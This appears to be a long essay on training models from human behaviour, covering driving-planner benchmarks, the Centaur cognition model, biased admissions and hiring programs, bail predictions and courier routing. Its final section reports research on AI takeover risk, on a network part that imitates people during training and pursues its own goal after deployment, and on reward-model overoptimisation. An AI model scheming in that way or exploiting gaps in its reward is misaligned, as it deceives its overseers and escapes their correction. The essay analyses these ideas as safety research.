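Wang and colleagues measured the relation with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. A smaller distance from the human path is supposed to be better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. They report −0.36 for seven planners, which could easily be due to chance, but the seven pairs of figures in their table give an even weaker −0.14. For eight planners, the rule-based NAVSIM score, which ignores closeness to the human path, had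 a correlation of 0.90.

Seven and eight planners are very small samples, and they are mostly different planners. The two comparisons also used different versions of the driving score. Only three planners appear in both, and for those the contrast is complete:

| Planner | Distance from human path (lower is closer) | NAVSIM score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 83.4 | 37.72 |
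| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 86.5 | 52.80 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 88.6 | 65.89 |

Among the three planners, the closer one was to the human path, the worse it drove. Three planners are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that the difference between the two correlations isn't only due to comparing different planners.

Agreement with people may be more informative when the models being compared are similar. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found that, within one family of models, more data and computing power improved both the match with human driving and the failure rate in simulation, in a regular way. The relation did not hold between families. A developer who trains a larger version of the same network can therefore learn something from a better match, but using the match to choose between two different designs is much riskier.

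The rule-based score was also sometimes wrong. A planner called SafeDrive had the best safety scores of the eight and ranked third overall on NAVSIM, but only fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly. Among the separate parts of the NAVSIM score, progress predicted the driving score best, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners avoided collisions in about 98% of cases or more, so there was little difference to measure, and the lower figure doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

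### Two drivers in different lanes

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a score that includes closeness to the human path can't measure driving quality alone. This problem is more basic than the crudeness of today's agreement scores, which could also explain a low correlation. The proof uses an empty, straight road with two lanes in the same direction, where the recorded human drove down the middle of the first lane. One planner does exactly the same, and another uses the second lane with the same speed and smoothness at every moment. Both obey every traffic rule, avoid every collision and give an equally comfortable ride, but the score ranks the first planner higher because it is closer to the human path.

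A program that simply replays the human's drive always gets full marks for closeness, whether the human drove well or badly, so no planner can beat it on that part of the score. Suppose closeness counts for 10% of the total score and driving quality for 90%. A planner that drives 2 points better than the human gains 1.8 points on the total, but if it scores 30 out of 100 for closeness, it loses 7. It finishes 5.2 points behind the replay despite driving better.

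Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, found a gap of this kind in their own planner. They compared it with a replay of the human's drive in simulations of 150 recorded scenes. On average, the planner scored 0.04 percentage points below the human on 16 rules about safety and traffic law, but 10.1 points below on the two rules that measure closeness to the recorded drive. A combined score would have made the planner look clearly worse than the human, mostly because it took a different path.

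Despite the tiny average difference, the planner had some real weaknesses. It did 2.9 points worse at keeping off surfaces that cars shouldn't use, 2.3 points worse on speed limits and 2.1 points worse at staying on the drivable surface. These lapses came mainly in the hardest scenes, where it also strayed furthest from the human's path. A large departure from that path was therefore a useful hint about where to look for trouble, even though closeness to it did not measure quality.

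Hajieghrary and colleagues' proof also depends on treating quality as whatever their other rules measure. If the human chose the first lane because the second one floods after rain, and no rule covers flooding, the two planners are not equally good. Only the closeness score then ranks the better choice higher, but it would rank the first lane just as highly if the human had picked it for no reason.

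People seem to have reasons that the rules leave out. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at NAVSIM scenes in which trained human drivers got low marks for lane keeping or progress. They paired each human path with an alternative that scored better on one of these measures, and judged which was preferable in context. When the choice involved a trade-off between lane keeping and progress, they preferred the human's path in 608 of 663 pairs (92%). A typical case was a driver who moved slightly out of the lane to get round a stopped vehicle. When the alternative differed only in making more progress, they preferred the human's slower path in 304 of 503 pairs (60%).

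The second figure is relevant to why human drivers lose points for progress on NAVSIM. Caution was right in most of the scenes that Song and colleagues chose, but in 40% of them the driver could reasonably have gone faster. One of the researchers labelled all the test pairs and discarded those that were too hard to judge, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Even so, they give reason to doubt that every departure from the human path is an error, or that every low score for a human is proof of bad driving.

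### Centaur and the letter J

Psychologists face a similar question when they use a model to explain how people think. In 2025 Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It can predict behaviour in 160 experiments, including the choices of participants left out of its training data, and it did well on some new tasks. The researchers concluded that a single model may capture many aspects of human thought.

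Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depended on what the participants had been asked to do. They chose the four tasks in which Centaur matched people best. In one, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. They see how many leaves and branches a tree has, press I to plant it or J to reject it, and then learn how many points the choice earned. Centaur normally receives the task instructions, followed by a description of what the participant saw and did in each round.

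Liu and Ding made three altered versions of this text. One removed the instructions, one kept only the participant's sequence of choices, and one replaced the instructions with a misleading one. The misleading instruction began, "You must always output the character J", and applied at every marker that comes before a choice, whatever else the text contained.

A model that obeyed would have matched people's choices very badly. Liu and Ding's score is the negative log of the probability the model gave to each choice the participant made, so lower is better. If a participant pressed J half the time and the model gave J a probability of 0.99, it would score 2.31 per choice on average. Giving both options equal probability would score 0.69.

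With the misleading instruction, Centaur still predicted people's choices more accurately than the models psychologists had designed for each task, on all four tasks. It also did so with no instructions. When it was given only the sequence of choices, it outperformed the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks.

On every task, Centaur's predictions were significantly worse with all three altered versions than with the original text. Liu and Ding accept that the model is sensitive to context, but suggest that it may have done better with the original text partly because that text resembled the training data. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in people's responses.

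Such patterns can be very useful for prediction. If a participant repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that uses only this fact scores 0.50 per choice instead of the 0.69 it would get by guessing, without any information about what the trees are for. The psychologists' models may predict less accurately because they describe how people learn about trees but leave out how often people press the same key twice in a row.

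But Centaur could understand the instruction perfectly and still do well on the test with the letter J after the first few rounds. Centaur has to predict what the participant does, and the text after the instruction shows the participant pressing both keys. A person reading that text would soon realise that the participant was ignoring the instruction, and would stop predicting J every time. The version without instructions has a similar problem, since the points after each round reveal much of the task. The strongest evidence for Liu and Ding's conclusion is the version with only the choices, which contains nothing about the task. Even that shows only that superficial patterns are enough to beat the older models on two tasks, not that Centaur uses nothing else when it has the full text.

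Liu and Ding don't reject the whole approach. They recommend testing such models on unusual cases, which the ordinary agreement score doesn't include.

### Changing the goal and keeping the surface

The examples of the brake light, the two lanes and the letter J all suggest that a better test is to change the goal, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the model's choices change. This separates the purpose of a decision from its surface features. The two usually occur together in the record, so a model that responds to either will agree with people.

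| Task | What changes | What stays the same | Choice that follows the goal | Choice that follows the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | The school closes | Streets, time of day | Take the direct road | Take the detour |
| Deliveries | The bakery now accepts deliveries all day | Customers, map | Drop the early detour | Keep it |
| Planting trees | Points now count against the participant | Trees, keys, layout of the text | Reject the trees that used to score well | Plant them |

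It also helps to do the opposite and keep the goal fixed while changing surface details, for instance by switching on the brake light on an empty road or swapping the I and J keys. A model that responds to the goal should keep making the same decisions.

Two precautions follow from the trouble with Centaur. The first is to tell the model about the change without also showing it old behaviour that contradicts it. In the tree task, that means testing the model's choices under the new scoring without giving it a long transcript of someone who played under the old scoring. The second is to give people the same change and compare the model's choices with theirs, rather than with perfect play. Some participants would misread or forget the new scoring, and a model that predicts people should predict those mistakes too.

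A failure can have causes other than the model's goal. A model that still takes the detour after the school closes may lack information about the closure, or have it in a form it can't use. A policy that drives a kart off the track may represent the edge accurately but steer badly. Before attributing a failure to the goal, a tester should check that the model can detect the change and can carry out the new action when directly instructed to.

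Passing isn't conclusive either. A model that only copies past decisions can pass the commuting test if it has the school calendar and its record includes holidays, because the record already shows what the person does when the school is closed. That is a good reason to trust the model with closures, but not with a change missing from the record, such as the child moving to a school across town. A tester learns most from changes the model hasn't seen where the right response is obvious to a person.

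The four positions should give different results on such tests. A program that copies people can pass when the record shows people responding to similar changes. A program that optimises a stated objective passes if the objective includes the part that changed, and otherwise behaves as before. A program that optimises an inferred reward passes if that reward captured the purpose of the detour and not just the habit of taking it. A combined policy may adjust only partly, because the reward favours the new choice while the imitation term still favours the old one.

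All this requires somebody to know the goal well enough to change it. The transport company can alter the bakery's opening hours, but nobody knows what the planners' extra 17 km a day were for. The company could still test the likely reasons one at a time. It could ask the planners to plan a hypothetical day with no lunch breaks, then one with no delivery times, and measure how much shorter their routes become. If none of these changes shortens the routes, habit becomes a more likely explanation.

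## What a model copies when people chose badly

If part of the transport company's extra 17 km a day came from habit, a model trained on the planners' routes learns that habit too. The harm depends largely on whether people's mistakes are random or shared.

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan write that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, which behavioural scientists call noise. Judges also make predictable mistakes, such as releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

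Copying can remove much of the noise, as Goldberg's models of psychologists did, but an error the decision-makers share remains and may matter more afterwards. Suppose a school's selectors mark applicants out of 100 and interview everyone with at least 60. They all take off 5 points for a foreign surname, and their marks also contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two applicants deserve 63, and one of them has a foreign surname. The selectors interview that applicant 42% of the time and the other 62% of the time. A model that predicts the average mark gives them 58 and 63, so it never interviews the applicant with the foreign surname and always interviews the other.

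The model has learned the selectors' penalty exactly, but the gap between these two applicants has grown from 20 percentage points to 100. For applicants who deserve 80, the gap closes. The selectors interview 93% of those with a foreign surname and 98% of the others, while the model selects them all. Removing the slips therefore helps strong applicants with foreign surnames but shuts out borderline ones.

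### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, in London, had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to make the first selection, according to the editorial *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). Franglen wanted to reduce the work and hoped to remove inconsistencies between the people who did it.

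Franglen analysed how the staff chose applicants, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was making the whole initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record.

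In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview only because of their sex or origin. The school cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact applicants who might have been affected, and offered places to three it had turned down.

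Franglen measured success by how closely the program agreed with the panel, and that measure could not have revealed the problem. Because the panel marked these applicants down, a program without the penalty would have scored worse.

IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* says that the school expected the program to make admissions fairer, but that it did the opposite. Lowry and Macpherson insist that the program only reflected bias that was already there. Both could be right, because a program that applies an old penalty consistently can reject borderline applicants whom the panel would sometimes have let through. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

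There is some evidence that the staff held the attitudes the program copied. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls colleagues warning that the school might now be overrun by poor-quality students from ethnic minorities. This is one person's memory of a bitter dispute, but it fits the commission's findings.

Copying selectors from several schools would probably not have solved the problem. St George's admitted more students from minorities than most London medical schools; 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster. A later national study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to the 28 British medical schools in 1990. Applicants from minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other differences. Having a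 European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name.

The program at St George's made the discrimination easier to prove. Doctors had suspected it for years, but a panel can give a different reason for each rejection, and a program's rule can be read. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew did not report it. The commission recommended that everyone who uses such a program in selection find out what is in it.

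### Predicting interviews and predicting hires

Franglen matched the panel's gradings, not how well students later did. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) could compare the two approaches in *Hiring as Exploration* because a large American company gave them 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, along with the results. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from the application alone. The company hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed.

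Li and colleagues trained one model to copy the recruiters by predicting who got an interview, using all 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017. They trained a second model, the outcome model, on the 2,617 applicants the recruiters interviewed, to predict which of them the company would hire. They then tested both models on people interviewed in 2018 and early 2019, and looked at the cases where the models disagreed.

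| Share of interviewees each model could choose | Hired, if only the copy chose them | Hired, if only the outcome model chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| Top 50% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Top 75% | 4.7% | 18.7% |

People favoured only by the outcome model were at least twice as likely to get the job. Among all interviewees, a high score from the copy was of no use to the company, and those who had one were, if anything, slightly less likely to be hired.

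The copy was nevertheless good at predicting recruiters' decisions. It ranked a random interviewed applicant above a random rejected one 77% of the time, while the outcome model ranked a hired interviewee above an unsuccessful one only 64% of the time. A buyer who compared these two figures would have chosen the copy. Li and colleagues report that companies that sell screening software commonly train on recruiters' decisions, because every past applicant then provides an example. Another common approach also uses all the data, but it treats everyone the recruiters rejected as a failure, which assumes that the recruiters were right to reject them.

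### People whose outcomes nobody saw

The comparison covers only people the recruiters had already chosen. The recruiters may have been excellent at rejecting hopeless applicants, and their preferences may have looked useless only because those applicants were gone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The company never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, just as a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial.

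One remedy is to weight each interviewed person to represent similar people who got no interview. Suppose the outcome model selects 100 applicants of type A and 100 of type B. The recruiters interviewed 20 of the As and 4 of the Bs, and the company hired 5 of those As and 2 of those Bs. Each interviewed A then counts five times and each interviewed B 25 times, which gives an estimate of 25 + 50 = 75 hires out of 200, or 37.5%. The estimate for the Bs rests on only four people, and it is too high if the recruiters picked those four for strengths the data don't show.

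With this method, Li and colleagues estimated that the company would have hired 32% of the people the outcome model chose, whereas it actually hired 10% of those the recruiters chose. They consider the method's assumption realistic here because the recruiters worked from standardised online forms and generally didn't see a cover letter or the layout of a CV.

They also tested the assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could recognise good applicants from details missing in the data, the strict ones would have let through only the applicants they liked best, and a larger share of their interviewees should have been hired, but it was not. They also used the random assignment to identify borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5%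 of those the outcome model rated highly and 5.6% of the rest, but this difference is barely larger than its standard error, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### Judges, a model of judges and a model of defendants

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. The missing outcomes for jailed defendants are harder to fill in because judges may notice things in court that no file contains.

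The researchers partly address the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the 90 released by the lenient judges and let the model jail the ten it considers riskiest. A judge released all of the remaining 80, so the researchers know what each of them did. They can compare these 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released, without guessing about anyone in jail. The number of releases must be equal because a court can always reduce missed hearings by jailing more people.

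In one simulation, following the model instead of the judges would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These figures rely on estimates of whether defendants the judges jailed would have appeared if released. But some of the judges' mistakes are visible without estimates. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

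The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and it too did better than the judges. This suggests that when a judge departed from the usual pattern, the cause was more often noise than insight. But the model still ranked defendants as judges generally did. If most judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to earlier missed hearings, this model would repeat the error in every case, while a model trained on which defendants returned to court could correct it.

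### Learning about people who rarely get a chance

Training on outcomes carries a different risk. At the company, Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires, so the data contained few examples of their success. A model that always picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of success may rarely select Black or Hispanic applicants for interviews, and without interviews there is no data to show whether its predictions about them were wrong.

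Li and colleagues therefore tried a version that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction.

If one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 4 points, their scores are about 14 and 18. The second applicant gets the interview, and the result makes the next prediction about similar people more precise. The bonus for uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate, so a group that does badly in interviews does not keep its advantage.

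| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Outcome model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Outcome model with bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models were far more likely than the recruiters to pick people the company wanted to hire, but the plain model cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half. Training on outcomes instead of past decisions does not remove the traces of those decisions, because they determined whose outcomes the company has.

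Li and colleagues could not run the bonus properly because they were working with old data. If the model selected 50 theatre graduates for interview and the recruiters had interviewed five, it could learn only from those five. This would slow its learning, and would make its estimates too high if the recruiters had picked the best five.

### The outcome can be biased too

Hiring is also a human decision. The company's interviewers graded candidates on technical skill, communication and "cultural fit", then voted. A model trained on hires therefore relies on the judgement of interviewers who spent hours with the candidate (and of the candidate, who had to accept the offer) instead of recruiters who spent little time on each application. That is probably an improvement, but if the interviewers favour people like themselves, the model learns to favour those people too. Li and colleagues accept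 this, and interpret their results as showing that the company could do better by its own standards.

Recruiters might also have accepted more failed interviews in order to find future top performers. If so, the copy's scores should have predicted success in the job. But among the 180 people with performance ratings, those whom the copy scored highly were less likely to get the top rating. The outcome model's scores had a small positive relation with top ratings, too weak to distinguish from chance. These results don't support the idea that recruiters could spot top performers, but they can't rule it out, because the sample is small and contains only people who got through every stage.

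The choice of outcome raises similar questions in court. Arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do, so a model that predicts arrests can learn patterns of policing. Missed hearings are a cleaner measure, but a judge may reasonably care more about violence, or about whether a defendant would lose custody of a child. The bail researchers found that their model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers some of these objections, but not the one about custody, which the data did not record.

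### Couriers who go to the nearest stop

A record can also be full of habits that harm nobody in particular but waste time every day. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied six months of parcel deliveries in Shanghai, with 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops. They trained a model to estimate the time between any two stops. Each time a courier finished a delivery, they computed the quickest remaining route and checked whether the courier went to the next stop on that route.

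Couriers followed the quickest route 47% of the time. With two parcels left, they picked the better order 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 14 or more left, they followed the quickest route less than 30% of the time.

In a preference model fitted to these choices, couriers were about 1.3% less likely to choose a stop if it was 1% farther away, but only about 0.3% less likely if it took 1% longer to reach. A stop's place on the quickest route made it 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical stop, but that advantage disappeared once the stop was 37% farther away than an alternative in both distance and time. Couriers favoured short distances more strongly early in the route, when there was most to plan, and during the evening rush hour. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul think couriers like quick wins and put off long drives that would save time overall.

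The researchers estimated that the median route took 54% longer than the quickest one. If couriers had a good reason for their choices, such as knowing about a traffic jam, their drives should have been faster than the model predicted. Instead, the median drive took 51% longer than predicted, and couriers who strayed further from the quickest route did no better against the prediction. Experience made little difference to the typical route. The median excess was 54% for couriers with more than 11 days in the data and 55% for the rest, although newcomers took more of the very bad routes.

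The figure of 54% is probably too high. Actual drives took much longer than predicted, and a solver that minimises predicted time will tend to pick the legs whose times the model underestimates most. The test for hidden knowledge also covers only knowledge that makes a drive faster. The data contain no information about the customers or the parcels, so a courier who visits an office before lunch because nobody is there afterwards, or who delivers a heavy box first to get rid of it, looks the same as one who picks the nearest stop on impulse.

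If the preference for near stops is mostly habit, a model that copies these couriers will also send the next van to the nearest stop. The distance term that helped the Brussels group's model could make these routes worse, because the couriers already give distance too much weight. The added term would have to measure travel time instead. A company therefore needs to know which mistake its people make before choosing an objective term to correct it.

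### Choices made in a hurry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a common mismatch between what systems trained on behaviour predict and what their designers hope to capture. A recommendation system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to learn what people like. Similarly, a model of a radiologist predicts diagnoses made on the spot, when its designers hope to capture the radiologist's considered opinion.

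The mismatch should be larger when people choose quickly. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking people to pick films recommended by strangers. The researchers assigned the strangers' names at random, so the names were unrelated to the films. People still favoured recommendations from strangers whose names suggested their own group, and did so more when rushed. A recommendation program trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

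Agan and colleagues then examined two ranking programs on Facebook. News Feed orders friends' posts, which people scroll through with little thought, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. The researchers asked users how much they wanted to see each item and compared the answers with Facebook's ranking. In the United States, when a user wanted to see two posts equally, News Feed tended to rank a post by a friend of the user's own race above one by a friend of another race. Own-race posts in the lowest quarter of stated interest ranked nearly as high as other posts in the second-lowest quarter. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India, but they detected no such bias in the friend suggestions in either country.

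The experiment with films is better evidence about the cause, because the two programs differ in many ways besides how quickly people made the choices behind them, and nobody outside Facebook knows exactly how the programs work. Users may also have overstated their interest in posts from other groups to look unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that such overstatement should have produced an apparent bias in the friend suggestions too.

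They also explain how a ranking program can enlarge a small bias. The program predicts a post's clicks using only the features it can measure, which leaves out other things that make one post better than another. Suppose people click on posts from their own group 1 percentage point more often. Click rates also vary between posts, with a standard deviation of 1 point from features the program can measure and 5 points from those it can't. If we compare a random post from each group, the own-group post has the higher actual click rate about 56% of the time. It has the higher predicted click rate 76% of the time, because the prediction leaves out most of the reasons the other post might have got more clicks. People read from the top, so the favoured posts then get more clicks, which can become the next round of training data.

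### Telling habit from knowledge

Some data that is easy to collect can separate a habit from a good reason, which a longer record can't do. Giving a planner the same day's orders twice, a few months apart, shows how much of a plan is noise. Giving the orders again without time pressure shows which choices the planner would change. If the planner keeps the detour to the bakery in both tests, the detour is deliberate, but it may still be a mistake.

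A company can also ask planners to note the reason whenever they override the software, before anyone knows how the day went. An analyst can then check whether overrides marked "customer closes early" led to fewer failed deliveries than the software's plan would have. Reasons planners give afterwards are less reliable, because they know the result by then and want to look sensible.

The strongest evidence comes from leaving part of the decision to chance, as the company in Li and colleagues' study did when it assigned applicants to recruiters at random. A delivery firm could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the van makes a detour, then compare the days with and without it. If nothing gets worse on the days without the detour, it was probably a habit. But a short trial can miss a reason that rarely matters. If the detour prevents a late delivery on one day in 50, there is about a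 two in three chance that 20 days without it will pass with no late delivery, and the company will then drop a detour that its planners were right to keep.

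## Is a copy safer than an optimiser?

A program that copies the transport company's planners may keep a wasteful detour, but it is unlikely to do anything that would shock them. Some researchers who study very capable AI systems care more about this than about performance. They worry that a powerful optimiser with access to bank accounts or laboratories could exploit a gap in its objective, as the boat in the lagoon did in a video game.

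### Why a good copy should be safe

The main attraction of a program that copies its user is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano puts it in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, so it won't plan to take over the world unless the user would.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the worst case, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. A program that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator away from behaviour so easily distinguished from a person's. More advanced imitators should copy people better, so on this argument they should not become more dangerous in this way. Cohen and Hutter think that systems which plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible do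 become more dangerous as they advance.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a version of this. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, a similar event is unlikely with the imitator in charge. The proof assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and that the imitator can ask the person for help when it is uncertain. It also requires the imitator's errors to stay small over its whole lifetime, so the guarantee doesn't cover an imitator that becomes accurate only after a bad start.

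The argument about extinction has little bearing on smaller harms. The program at St George's closely copied the school's selection panel, including its discrimination. A copy of a fraudster would commit fraud, and somebody could run thousands of copies at once. The argument also doesn't fully cover today's leading language models, because developers train them by reinforcement learning after the imitation stage.

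### Could a copy turn into a better planner?

People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well may learn to plan too. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that the model probably won't learn to plan exactly as people do, and that a small difference could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan the same way without that limit. Money, influence and control over people could then be useful to the model for almost any goal.

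Suppose one of the transport company's planners thinks a week ahead. On an ordinary morning, someone who thought a century ahead would choose much the same routes, so we can't tell from a record of routes which kind of planner produced it. The planner's emails would be better evidence, because they would cover thousands of afternoons on which the planner could have tried to take over a rival company and didn't. Each of those afternoons makes it less likely that the planner thinks a century ahead.

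Cohen and Hutter's reply relies on evidence of this kind. They point out that no human has ever planned in the fully optimal way, in any context, so a learner clever enough to take over the world should notice the difference between human and optimal planning. A model that acted like a person in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few would also be a strangely complicated explanation of the record. If a slightly different model fits the record better, training should move towards it.

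This is a good reply when the record covers much of human life, but a weaker one when the record is narrow, such as a record of delivery routes. A model that can only output routes has few ways to seize control, though a company might later let a model trained on routes sign contracts. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters, and noted that errors in imitation may be harmless and that designers could choose kinds of model that can't plan.

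Cohen and Hutter also answer the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a program able to simulate a person reasoning towards a goal must contain such reasoning itself. In their version of the argument, the reasoning then finds that the best way to reach its goal is to gain control over people. They reply that reasoning only produces a plan, which something else has to carry out. A model that predicts a burglar's emails has to represent the burglary, but it outputs only the next words. (If another program sends those emails, the plan does go ahead, though only as cleverly as the burglar would have managed.)

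A third argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, is harder to dismiss. Part of a neural network might develop its own goal and understand that training will change that part if it predicts people badly. It would then imitate people during training and pursue its own goal after deployment.

Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, training selects parts of the network only for predicting the next human action, so a part does not have to represent a world that continues after the prediction, or plan for one. Second, during training the scheming part would only approve predictions that another part had already worked out. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually turn the scheming part into something more useful. They admit that the second reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

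### The robot that always fails

These arguments assume the copy is good, but a machine often can't do what a person does. In Christiano's example from *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The pile collapses the other 5% of the time. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, which the person never takes. It can, however, knock the pile over just as the person does.

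Suppose the designer looks for the robot policy with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour, the same measure that combined methods use as a penalty. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If it succeeds slowly even once in a million trials, the divergence is infinite, because the person is never slow. The policy with the smallest divergence is therefore the one that always fails.

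The imitation calculation gives the same result. Of the 100 demonstrations, 95 show a fast success, which has zero probability under every policy available to the robot. The robot can raise the probability of only the five failures, and it maximises that probability by always failing.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) mentions adding random noise to both the person's behaviour and the learner's as a practical way to avoid infinite divergences. Suppose the designer adds normally distributed noise to all stacking times. The divergence of a slow success is then 7²/(2σ²) − ln 0.95, where 7 is the difference in seconds and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 2 seconds, the divergence is 6.2 and the closest copy succeeds in only 4% of trials. With σ = 5 seconds, the divergence is 1.0 and the closest copy succeeds in 88%.

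Whether the robot works therefore depends on the amount of noise. A designer who picks five seconds has in effect judged that finishing matters more than speed. That judgement is part of an objective, and the demonstrations alone don't contain it.

Christiano concluded that it is sensible to fall back on optimisation. The robot could infer a reward from the person's behaviour and maximise it, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce what the person meant to do. He still hoped somebody would repair direct imitation, because he wanted to avoid the problems of maximisation too. Letting the person demonstrate by operating the robot's own arm would fix this example, because the person would then be slow as well.

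The example also qualifies the claim that a copy does nothing the person wouldn't do. Collapses were rare with the person but happened in every trial with the robot. If they had been gas leaks, the closest copy would have caused a leak every time. In general, if the person produces an outcome with probability p, making it certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p). That is 3.0 for an outcome the person produces in one trial in 20, 6.9 for one in 1,000 and 13.8 for one in a million.

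### Pushing a learned reward too far

If a robot needs some optimisation, its designer has to decide how much. Language-model developers met this problem when they trained models to score highly on a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for so many tests, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models.

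At first both scores rose. As the optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score levelled off and then fell. When the language model generated n answers and kept the one the smaller reward model liked best, the true score followed the formula

R = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the divergence from the original language model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the true score is 0.8 at a divergence of 1 and peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25. By a divergence of 25 the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve.

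Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the learned score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, then on average half of any improvement in the learned score is real, so the true score would keep rising, but more slowly. Since it fell, the reward model's errors must have followed some other pattern. The model may, for instance, have overrated kinds of answer that were rare or absent in its comparison data.

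For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. They found that policies trained with the penalty were no better than those trained without it at the same distance from the original, but warned that this result might depend on their settings. The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that fit the policy directly to people's comparisons.

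More comparisons allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows extremely slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the true gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. With 1,000 comparisons, log M is 6.9. A divergence of 20 then gives no more gain than one of 6.9, and the extra freedom only leaves room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With a million comparisons, log M is 13.8, so a thousand times more data raises the largest possible gain by 41%.

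Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the judge. The experiments therefore measure how far optimisation can drift from the judge's scores, but not how far those scores are from what people want.

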